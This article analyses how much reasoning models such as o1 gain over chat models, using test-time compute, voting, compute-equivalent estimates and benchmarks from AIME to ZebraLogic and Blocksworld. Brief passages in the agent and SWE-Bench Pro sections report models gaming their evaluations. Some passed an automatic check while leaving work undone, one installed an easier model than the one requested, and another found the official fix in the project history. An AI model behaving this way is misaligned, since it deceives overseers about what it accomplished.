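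OpenAI gives no score for a majority vote among 1,000 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the last step came from the extra attempts and how much from the scoring function. Other research suggests that the scoring function mattered. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt keeps growing with more attempts, while the gains from voting tend to level off. The gains from selection by a learned scoring function tend to level off too, though OpenAI's result shows that the extra attempts still helped.

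On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score only slightly, from 77.3% to 78.0%. It helped o1-preview much more, from 73.3% to 78.3%, and GPT-4o rose from 50.6% to 56.1%. With voting, o1-preview therefore scored slightly higher than o1. One likely reason for o1's small gain is that it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, which is easy on multiple-choice questions because they offer few wrong options.

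Programming offers a better way to choose among attempts, since a program can be run. OpenAI's entry in the 2024 informatics olympiad, a system called o1-ioi, relied on this. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the system chose its submissions. The contest divides each problem into subtasks that earn points separately, and o1-ioi worked on each subtask in turn:

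1. It generated 10,000 candidate programs. (The paper gives this number per subtask in one place and per problem in another.)
2. It wrote further programs to produce 256 random test inputs and to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask.
3. It ran the candidates on the inputs and grouped together those that gave identical outputs on all of them.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with deductions for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group.
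5. It submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks and moving between them until it had used its 50 submissions.

The third step resembles a majority vote, except that two programs count as agreeing if they behave alike, even if their code differs. OpenAI tuned the deductions by simulating earlier olympiads.

| System | Submissions per problem | Choice of submissions | Score out of 600 |
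|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | the procedure above | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | none | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | the candidates with the most test-time compute | 396 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points, so o1-ioi only just cleared it even with 10,000 submissions. On simulated Codeforces contests, simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full procedure added only another 122 points.

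OpenAI later gave the same olympiad problems to an early version of o3. The model generated 1,024 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, without any of o1-ioi's grouping and ranking. OpenAI found that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself, by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution. With about a tenth as many samples, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi had with 10,000 submissions, as further training had improved the model's use of each chain of thought.

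### The gain as extra training compute

o1's improvement over GPT-4o may come from its extra training, from the many more tokens it wrote, or both. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI tried to measure the improvement and divide it between these two causes. They asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI calls this extra amount the compute-equivalent gain.

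To calculate it, Ho and Berg first took OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve, f, that gives a benchmark score for each amount of pre-training compute. They then found the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score and divided the compute at that point by the compute used to train the chat model:

compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(reasoning model's score) / chat model's training compute

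To match o1's score on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training. Across benchmarks and model pairs, the estimated multiplier ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning training took much less compute. Ho and Berg think it most likely added less than 20% to the training compute, and Ord suggests nearer 1% for the first reasoning models.

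The factor of 9 is very rough. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 is based on GPT-4o, and the fitted curve ignores improvements in pre-training methods, which could make the gain look smaller than it was. Most importantly here, the factor reflects the combined effect of o1's training and its long answers.

To separate the effect of the reasoning training from that of the tokens, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking is due to the training, and the further gain from switching thinking on is due to the tokens. They found a roughly even split. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

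### Why another analysis gives the tokens most of the credit

Ord used the same data and the same assumption about the two Claude models but reached a different conclusion. Claude 3.7 writes more than Claude 3.5 even when extended thinking is off, which Ho and Berg acknowledged as a problem for their division of the gain. Claude 3.7's answers were two to three times as long, so some of the gain they credited to training may have come from extra tokens in the visible answer.

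Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different token counts and read off the score at the number of tokens Claude 3.5 had used. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5's actual score is what the training contributed at equal length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

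| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5's answers. Ord notes that the 92% figure for Mock AIME depends partly on drawing a straight line near the bottom of the scale, where the true curve is probably flatter. He also tried S-shaped curves, and longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

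A good part of the disagreement comes from how the two analyses treat the longer visible answers. Ord's line for Mock AIME rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that slope, making answers two to three times as long adds 9 to 14 points. Crediting those points to training instead of tokens would raise training's share of the gain from 8% to between 27% and 37%, much closer to Ho and Berg's estimate of half.

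Ord also divided the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg divided it in multiples of training compute. On an S-shaped curve, the same ten points can correspond to a small multiple in the middle and a very large one near the top, so the two methods could give different shares even if they treated every token the same way. Ord's method is better for the narrower question of what the tokens contribute, because it compares the models at equal length.

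Ord calculates his percentages by adding the training first, at the short length, and then the tokens, so they do not mean that a chat model could get 82% of the improvement just by writing more. Adding the tokens first would give them a much smaller share. On AIME, a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by 4 of the 65 points that separated it from o1, so the tokens would account for about 6% of the gain and the training for 94%. Voting is not the same as one long chain, but GPT-4o did no better when Wu and colleagues had it revise its own answers.

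The two results are consistent if training mainly teaches a model to use a long chain of thought. A model without that training gains little from extra tokens, and a trained model loses most of the training's benefit when it can't use them. Ord describes the training similarly. His figures are best read as the share of the improvement that a trained model would lose if it had to answer as briefly as its predecessor.

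### What can be said about o1 itself

The factor of 9 is for o1, but it combines the effects of training and tokens, and both estimates of the split are based on Claude. Repeating the analysis on o1 would require the model it was built from, along with scores and token counts for both. Ord points out that this would be easy for people inside the leading companies but is hard for anyone else.

The left-hand chart in OpenAI's launch post gives some indirect evidence. AIME accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, roughly half the slope of the chart for test-time compute. Ord estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as three times the reasoning tokens. He checked this against o3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning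 training. In OpenAI's comparison, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which is consistent with Ord's estimate.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra tokens often seem to use compute more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning, at least on tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning. But it argues that the evidence for Ord's exact ratio is weak, because he read the slopes off a few points on charts without numbers. The slope also depends on the training method. In one smaller-scale study of reinforcement learning, the better of two methods improved accuracy more than twice as steeply as the other.

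Training can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed about 5 million for the same accuracy. Earlier, the December 2024 version of o1 had also needed fewer tokens than o1-preview for a given score. For any one version of a model, using more tokens may still be the quickest way to raise its score.

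## How large are the gains in mathematics, science and programming?

OpenAI's launch post compared o1 with GPT-4o on many tests besides AIME, and o1's lead ranged from 65 percentage points to less than 3. Points are hard to compare across tests, however. GPT-4o already answered 88% of MMLU correctly, so even a perfect model could have added only 12 points. It is more informative to ask what share of GPT-4o's errors o1 removed:

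share of errors removed = (o1's score − GPT-4o's score) / (100 − GPT-4o's score)

The scores below come from the appendix to OpenAI's post and are for a single attempt at each problem.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 82% |
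| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 20% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 23% |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 9.1 | 29% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% | 10.1 | 28% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1673 | 865 | |

GPT-4o got about 41% of the physics questions wrong, and o1 reduced that to 7%. In biology, the error rate fell only from 38% to 31%. GPT-4o's scores in the two subjects were almost the same, so the starting score can't explain why o1 gained so much more in physics.

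o1 made large gains on the two mathematics tests without images, but it made only 28% fewer errors on MathVista, probably because further reasoning doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

### How firm are these figures?

OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% (1.8 of 15 problems) in the text but 9.3% (1.4 problems) in the table. The difference hardly affects the comparison with o1, which made 71% fewer errors than GPT-4o by the first figure and 72% fewer by the second.

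The starting score on MATH matters more. In *simple evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results, three versions of GPT-4o score between 68.5% and 76.6%, above the 60.3% in the launch post. Measured against the highest of these scores, o1's gain is 18.2 points instead of 34.5, though its error rate is still 78% lower. OpenAI warns that results are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It also tested o1 and later models on MATH-500, a newer set of similar problems, so o1 and GPT-4o may not have faced the same questions.

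On MMLU, o1-preview scores higher than the full o1 in the launch table, 92.3% to 90.8%. OpenAI probably swapped the two numbers. Its December 2024 system card lists them the other way round, and its notes for developers also put o1 ahead, at 91.8%. If 92.3% is right, o1 made 36% fewer errors than GPT-4o did in the launch table, not 23% fewer.

The system card also reports MMLU scores in 14 other languages, for which OpenAI hired professional translators. o1 beat o1-preview in all 14. Its lead over GPT-4o was 3.6 points in English and 13.4 points in Yoruba, where GPT-4o made far more errors. In proportion, the improvement was similar: o1 made about a third fewer errors than GPT-4o in both languages, and between 31% and 40% fewer across all 15.

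The biology result is also weak because it rests on few questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the subject scores average out to the overall scores only if about 86 are in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. A gain of 7.6 points in biology is therefore about one and a half more questions answered correctly. The contrast between physics and chemistry is more reliable because each has dozens of questions.

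### Calculation and recall

Physics questions often require working through a series of equations, whereas many questions in biology and on MMLU depend on knowing a particular fact. Chemistry has many questions of both kinds. OpenAI's table suggests that o1's reasoning helps most with calculation and least with recall. This fits Noam Brown's remark that thinking for longer doesn't help with recalling a fact.

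OpenAI's table can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't separate the questions by what they require. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to doing so, with ordinary models. It collects 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, between prompts that asked for step-by-step working and prompts that asked for an immediate answer. Working in steps added an average of 12.3 points in mathematics and 14.2 on symbol-manipulation tasks. Outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic, the average score was 56.8% with the steps and 56.1% without them.

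Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain from chains of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output. They also divided problem-solving into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, such as solving them. Chains of thought mainly improved execution, but giving the equations to a conventional solver worked better.

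These were prompted models without o1's training, so the result may not fully apply to o1. o1 scored higher than GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, including many that involve little mathematics. Either long reasoning also helps somewhat in these subjects, or o1's extra training improved it in ways largely unrelated to the reasoning tokens. Chat models could make similar progress on MMLU. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 90.8% on MMLU in *simple evals*, one point behind o1, but it was still nine points behind on MATH.

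o1's large gains came on problems that require calculation and that GPT-4o often got wrong. It did not gain on MGSM, a set of primary-school mathematics problems in several languages, where it scored 89.3% and the three versions of GPT-4o scored 89.9% to 90.3%. OpenAI regards this test as saturated, meaning that the remaining errors are a poor measure of a model's ability. GPT-4o could already do the few steps that such problems need, so o1's longer chains of reasoning did not help.

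OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 became the first model to outscore them. OpenAI cautioned that this does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. Judging by the subject scores, o1's overall result was due mostly to physics.

### Contest programming

Like mathematics contests, programming contests consist of short, self-contained problems with definite answers, and o1's gains on them were also large. In simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o reached a rating of 808 (11th percentile of human competitors), o1-preview 1258 (62nd percentile) and o1 1673 (89th percentile).

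Codeforces ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. A competitor rated d points higher should finish ahead with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. The 865 points between GPT-4o and o1 mean odds of about 145 to 1, if the simulated ratings are accurate.

According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI simulated contests from Division 1, the harder division, held in December 2023 and during 2024. All of them took place after the models' training data cut-off, and OpenAI also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems. It ran the full set of tests for each problem and enforced the time and memory limits.

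It is less clear how much of o1's improvement came from reasoning and how much from testing its own programs. The same paper says o1 was trained to write and run code in a secure environment, to check whether a program compiles and passes the sample tests. But the system card, from two months earlier, says o1 does not support code execution. If o1 could run its programs during the simulated contests and GPT-4o could not, part of the gap between them came from that advantage.

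Independent evaluations also show gains, but smaller ones. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that collected evidence on o1 from many sources, reports that o1 models raised the share of USA Computing Olympiad problems solved at the first attempt from 11.2% to 33.9%. Scale, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, tested models on 1,000 private programming prompts covering tasks such as writing, optimising and documenting code. It ranked o1-mini first and o1-preview second. Because the prompts are private, models are unlikely to have trained on them. o1-mini is the smaller model, so its lead suggests that its specialised training mattered more on these prompts than general knowledge.

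An early version of o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, in the top 0.2% of competitors. Scores on very short programming exercises had almost no room to improve. In *simple evals*, GPT-4o already scored 90% to 91% on HumanEval, which asks for single Python functions, and o1-preview scored 92.4%.

### Repairing real software

Software engineers spend much of their time changing large existing programs, which means finding the relevant code and editing it without breaking anything else. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests.

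OpenAI ran the system card's version of this test with Agentless, a scaffold (a surrounding program) that guides a model through finding the faulty code and writing a repair. It gave each model five tries at writing a repair and averaged the success rate over the tries that produced one.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 33% |
| o1-preview | 41.3% |
| o1, system card version | 40.9% |
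| o1, version of 17 December 2024 | 48.9% |
| o3, early version | about 72% |

The figures for GPT-4o and o3 are calculated from the differences reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. That paper also reports that o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, whereas the system card shows no improvement. The paper's figure must be for a later version of o1 than the one in the system card, because the 17 December version gained 7.6 points. OpenAI described that version as newly post-trained but did not say whether the scaffold was the same.

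Even with a score of 48.9% on SWE-bench, o1 made only about 24% fewer errors than GPT-4o, a much smaller reduction than in mathematics or physics. The system card version of o1 had the same success rate on SWE-bench as o1-preview, although o1's contest rating had been 415 points higher than o1-preview's. Skill at self-contained programming puzzles evidently carried over only in part to the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench.

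HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that involve several files and common web frameworks, gave a similar result. o1-preview completed about 10 percentage points more of the projects at the first attempt than GPT-4o, and o1 added another 3 points to reach 63.9%. Together, these gains eliminated roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's errors. Astra provides no public test cases, so OpenAI could not use them to choose among candidate programs as it had done at the informatics olympiad.

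OpenAI also tested the models on questions from its own interviews for research engineers. o1 beat GPT-4o by 18 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, using a vote among 32 answers, and by 10 points on the programming problems, with one attempt. OpenAI noted that these questions take about an hour, while real research projects take months or years.

### Working as an agent

In an agent task, the model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. Besides producing a good chain of thought at the start, it therefore has to use its tools correctly, notice when something has failed and keep track of what remains to be done.

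The system card's agent results are mixed. In MLE-bench, models compete in 75 past data science contests from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. The o1 models' rate of winning a bronze medal or better was at least 6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. But with ten attempts per contest, o1-preview won a medal in 37% of contests, compared with 24% for o1.

o1-preview was also ahead in a set of computer security exercises. With 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 46% of the exercises set at high-school level and 13% of those at university level, while o1-preview solved 50% and 25%. OpenAI put most of the gap down to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It also observed that o1 often had good ideas but carried them out badly, and sometimes stuck to a strategy that was not working.

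None of the models completed OpenAI's hardest agent tasks, which included setting up a particular language model on a server. Some attempts passed the automatic check, but OpenAI inspected them and found major parts undone. In several attempts, the tested model had installed an easier language model than the one requested.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested an earlier version of o1 before the release. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than an existing public model. METR then adapted the scaffold to o1, partly by having the model generate six options at each step and choose one. With this scaffold, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. It also outperformed the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude was still using the simple scaffold, so the difference can't be attributed to o1's reasoning alone. METR estimated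 that around 70% of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used a tool incorrectly.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) classifies 32 failed runs by o1 and 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 according to how they failed.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
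| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall in repeated actions matches OpenAI's description of o1 as changing its approach when the current one fails. The rest is harder to interpret because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from more difficult ones, and because Kwa and colleagues examined only a few dozen runs.

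*Reasoning Model Evaluations* reports mixed results from outside tests of agents. Researchers at the Turing Institute found that o1-preview solved 65% of a set of software security challenges, more than any other model they tried. But o1-preview brought no significant improvement on Cybench, a set of 40 professional security exercises. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research, o1-mini scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.8%. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, o1-mini scored 37%, close to GPT-4o's 35% and far below Claude's 58%.

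The last two results concern the smallest o1 model, so they are weak evidence about o1 itself. But according to the website, researchers tend to choose tasks where they expect an improvement and may not report disappointing results. The published record therefore probably makes o1 look better than a random selection of tasks would.

### Separating reasoning from training

OpenAI's table doesn't show how much of o1's gain comes from its extra training and how much from its reasoning tokens. Except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting, which an ordinary user might not get.

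GPT-4o may also have done some reasoning before answering. In *simple evals*, OpenAI uses prompts that lead chat models to write out their working in the visible answer, so the comparison there is between short and long chains of reasoning. According to *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, Epoch AI tried two ways of having GPT-4o use more tokens on GPQA. Both improved its accuracy, but it remained well behind o1-preview with the same number of output tokens.

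Many newer models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers can switch off the reasoning without changing the model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several reasoning settings on four benchmarks, and seven of the models could also run with reasoning off. Two of the benchmarks involve agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the study used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off and at the highest setting tested.

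| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-sol | Errors removed | Claude Sonnet 5 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% to 99.7% | 99% | 79.7% to 97.3% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% to 93.1% | 61% | 81.8% to 90.0% | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3% to 82.0% | 47% | 75.3% to 75.3% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 43.2% to 59.1% | 28% | 50.0% to 50.0% | 0% |

The SWE-Bench Pro scores are from a corrected version of the test. In the original, agents could find the official fix in the project's history, and GPT-5.6-sol found it much more often at high effort.

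With training held fixed, reasoning removes most errors in contest mathematics, about half in science and a smaller share in software work, the same order as for o1. The agent results are uncertain because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and with 44 tasks the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

An agent also still works in steps when its reasoning is switched off, rather than answering at once. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model, solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The extra commands and their results may replace some of the chain of thought, which would make the benefit of reasoning tokens look smaller in agent tasks than in mathematics.

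The mathematics figures may instead overstate what reasoning adds to a good chat model. GPT-5.6-terra scored 97.0% on AIME 2026 at its highest setting but only 7.3% with reasoning off, which is lower than GPT-4o's score on the 2024 exam. A model trained to rely on long chains of reasoning may do worse without them than a model trained to answer directly.

### The same benchmarks in late 2026

Newer models score close to the maximum on the tests that established o1's reputation. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.7% on AIME 2026, or one wrong answer in 300 attempts. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with o1's 77.3%. OpenAI had already written in September 2024 that MATH no longer distinguished the best models, and o3 later scored about 98% on MATH-500.

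Contest programming has seen similar gains. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a specialised system that beat the highest human score on recent problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. The system was trained further on contest problems and repeatedly refines its answers.

Models still have more room to improve on agent benchmarks. The best scores Sun and colleagues recorded were 85.4% on Terminal-Bench, by GPT-5.6-sol, and 72.7% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, by DeepSeek V4 Flash.

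Newer models can match some of o1's scores without long reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both score above 81% on GPQA Diamond, higher than o1 did at its maximum setting.

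## How large are the gains on logic puzzles and planning?

A logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so it tests reasoning and requires little outside knowledge. Researchers can also make it gradually harder by adding pieces. On logic grids and simple planning problems, o1 and o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o, but their accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew. The gain was much smaller on visual puzzles that each follow a new rule.

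### Logic grid puzzles

In a logic grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, and the solver uses clues to work out who lives where, what each person drinks, and so on. For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles, with two to six houses and two to six attributes per house. For each puzzle, their program filled in a grid at random, listed clues that were true of it, and removed clues as long as the rest still allowed only one solution.

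ZebraLogic measures a puzzle's difficulty partly by the size of its search space, which is the number of ways to fill in the grid before reading the clues. With N houses and M attributes, this is (N!)^M, because the N values of each attribute can go in N! orders. A grid with three houses and three attributes has 216 possible fillings, and one with six of each has about 1.4 × 10^17. The paper also counts how often Z3, a conventional logic solver, runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack. Straightforward deduction is usually enough to solve a puzzle with no such contradictions.

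| Puzzle size | Possible grids | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 1,000 | 80.0% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 19.6% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Large | 1 million to 10 billion | 2.5% | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| X-Large | 10 billion or more | 0.5% | 17.0% | 42.5% |
| All | | 31.7% | 71.4% | 81.0% |

Overall, o1 made 72% fewer errors than GPT-4o, the same reduction as on AIME. GPT-4o solved one of the 200 largest puzzles, and o1 solved 85. The comparison slightly favours o1, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and took the best result. Using a bigger chat model helped little. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, solved 32.6% of all the puzzles and none of the largest.

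o1-preview wrote an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote 544 tokens of visible working. On puzzles where Z3 met fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts its token count levelled off, although the puzzles kept getting harder. Lin and colleagues suggest that it had reached the limit of its reasoning capacity.

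### Solving a small grid

One of the ZebraLogic puzzles has three houses, numbered from left to right. Eric, Peter and Arnold each have a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). In slightly shortened form, the clues are:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
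5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Clue 1 puts Arnold in house 2 or house 3. If he lived in house 3, the milk drinker would have to be in house 1 or house 2, because Arnold drinks water. Clue 6 rules out house 2. Clue 4 rules out house 1, because it puts a cook to the left of the milk drinker and there is no house to the left of house 1. So Arnold must live in house 2.

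The rest follows by elimination. The milk drinker cannot be in house 1 or house 2, so Eric lives in house 3. That leaves Peter in house 1, drinking tea. The cook is in house 2, directly to Eric's left. The photographer is not in house 1, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
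| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

The wrong guess took only a few sentences to reject, and rejecting it established a fact that every later step could use. In a larger puzzle, the solver may have to make a second guess while still testing the first, and must remember which conclusions depend on which guess. A long chain of thought records the guesses and their conclusions, so the model doesn't have to recompute them in its layers.

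Lin and colleagues saw o1 notice contradictions and return to earlier clues in ChatGPT's summaries of its reasoning, which they rarely saw GPT-4o do. Asking GPT-4o to check its answer raised its score only from 31.7% to 33.0%, and a second check lowered it to 32.1%. However, o1's visible explanations were often incomplete. In one typical case, it ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a person and concluded that he lived in house 3, without mentioning house 2.

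### 128 attempts and a solver

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4o attempt each puzzle 128 times. The majority answer was correct on 37.6% of the puzzles, about the same as with 32 attempts (38.0%). If a perfect judge had picked a correct answer whenever there was one, the score would have been 69.1%, close to o1-preview's 71.4%. The 128 attempts used about 70,000 tokens per puzzle, roughly 12 times as many as o1-preview used. On the largest puzzles, the score with a perfect judge would have been only 7.0%, because for most of them none of the 128 attempts was correct.

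A program can check answers to these puzzles perfectly once someone has translated the clues into formal logic. Each puzzle has only one solution, so any grid that satisfies all the clues is correct. But a conventional solver can use the same translation to solve the puzzle directly.

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, had a language model translate the clues and an exact solver look for solutions. If the solver found none or more than one, the model revised its translation. This method raised the ZebraLogic score of a version of the open model Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters from 52.7% to 84.9%, higher than o1's. On the largest puzzles, its score rose from 0% to 51.5%.

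In the same experiment, Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each response to 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1-preview used on an average puzzle. Without the solver, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length solved 27.5% of the puzzles, compared with 66.1% for a version trained to answer directly. The reasoning version probably often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

### Visual puzzles

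ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so practice on one is of limited help with the next. ARC Prize tested o1-preview and four other models on a public set of puzzles and an unpublished, semi-private set.

| Model | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
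|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

On the semi-private puzzles, o1-preview made only 14% fewer errors than GPT-4o. It scored barely higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, and took much longer. Greenblatt's brute-force method with GPT-4o had scored 43%.

ARC Prize suggested that o1 had learned to reuse familiar patterns of reasoning, which helps in contest mathematics but not when a puzzle needs a new pattern. This was a guess, since ARC Prize had no access to o1's training data or hidden reasoning. It also doubted that more compute alone would close the gap. It expected accuracy to keep rising along OpenAI's curve as long as an outside checker could confirm the answers. But beating ARC-AGI by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, which ARC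 Prize considered impractical.

OpenAI's next model, o3, did much better. In December 2024 a preview version scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles at about $200 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. For that test, OpenAI had ARC Prize set both the number of parallel samples and the reasoning effort. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 60.8% at high effort for about $0.50 per puzzle. The preview scored 15 points higher at 400 times the cost, though some of that difference may come from changes to the model.

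In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. No commercial system it tested that spring reached 9%. Specialised systems have since scored much higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in ARC Prize's competition scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in December 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Scores depend on whether a model can keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the test software retained earlier reasoning and condensed old material. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with standard software that carries forward only the notes a model saves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with an adapter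 for the provider's own system, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

### Planning with blocks

In a planning problem, a model must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Within a week of o1-preview's release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on PlanBench, a set of planning problems they had developed in 2022 (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). Most of the problems came from Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The main set had 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps.

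Valmeekam and colleagues also disguised the problems by replacing the names of objects and actions with unrelated words or random strings. The rules stayed the same, so a solver that relied only on the rules would do equally well on both versions. A longer paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added Logistics, a package delivery task, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid.

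| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| The same, disguised with unrelated words | 52.8% |
| The same, disguised with random strings | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 94% |
| Logistics, disguised with random strings | 52% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% |

GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and the best chat model, Llama 3.1, solved 62.6%. No chat model reached 5% on the version with unrelated words. o1-preview's gain on that version was therefore large, but its success rate was still at most about half its rate on the ordinary problems, evidently because it relied partly on the familiar meanings of the words.

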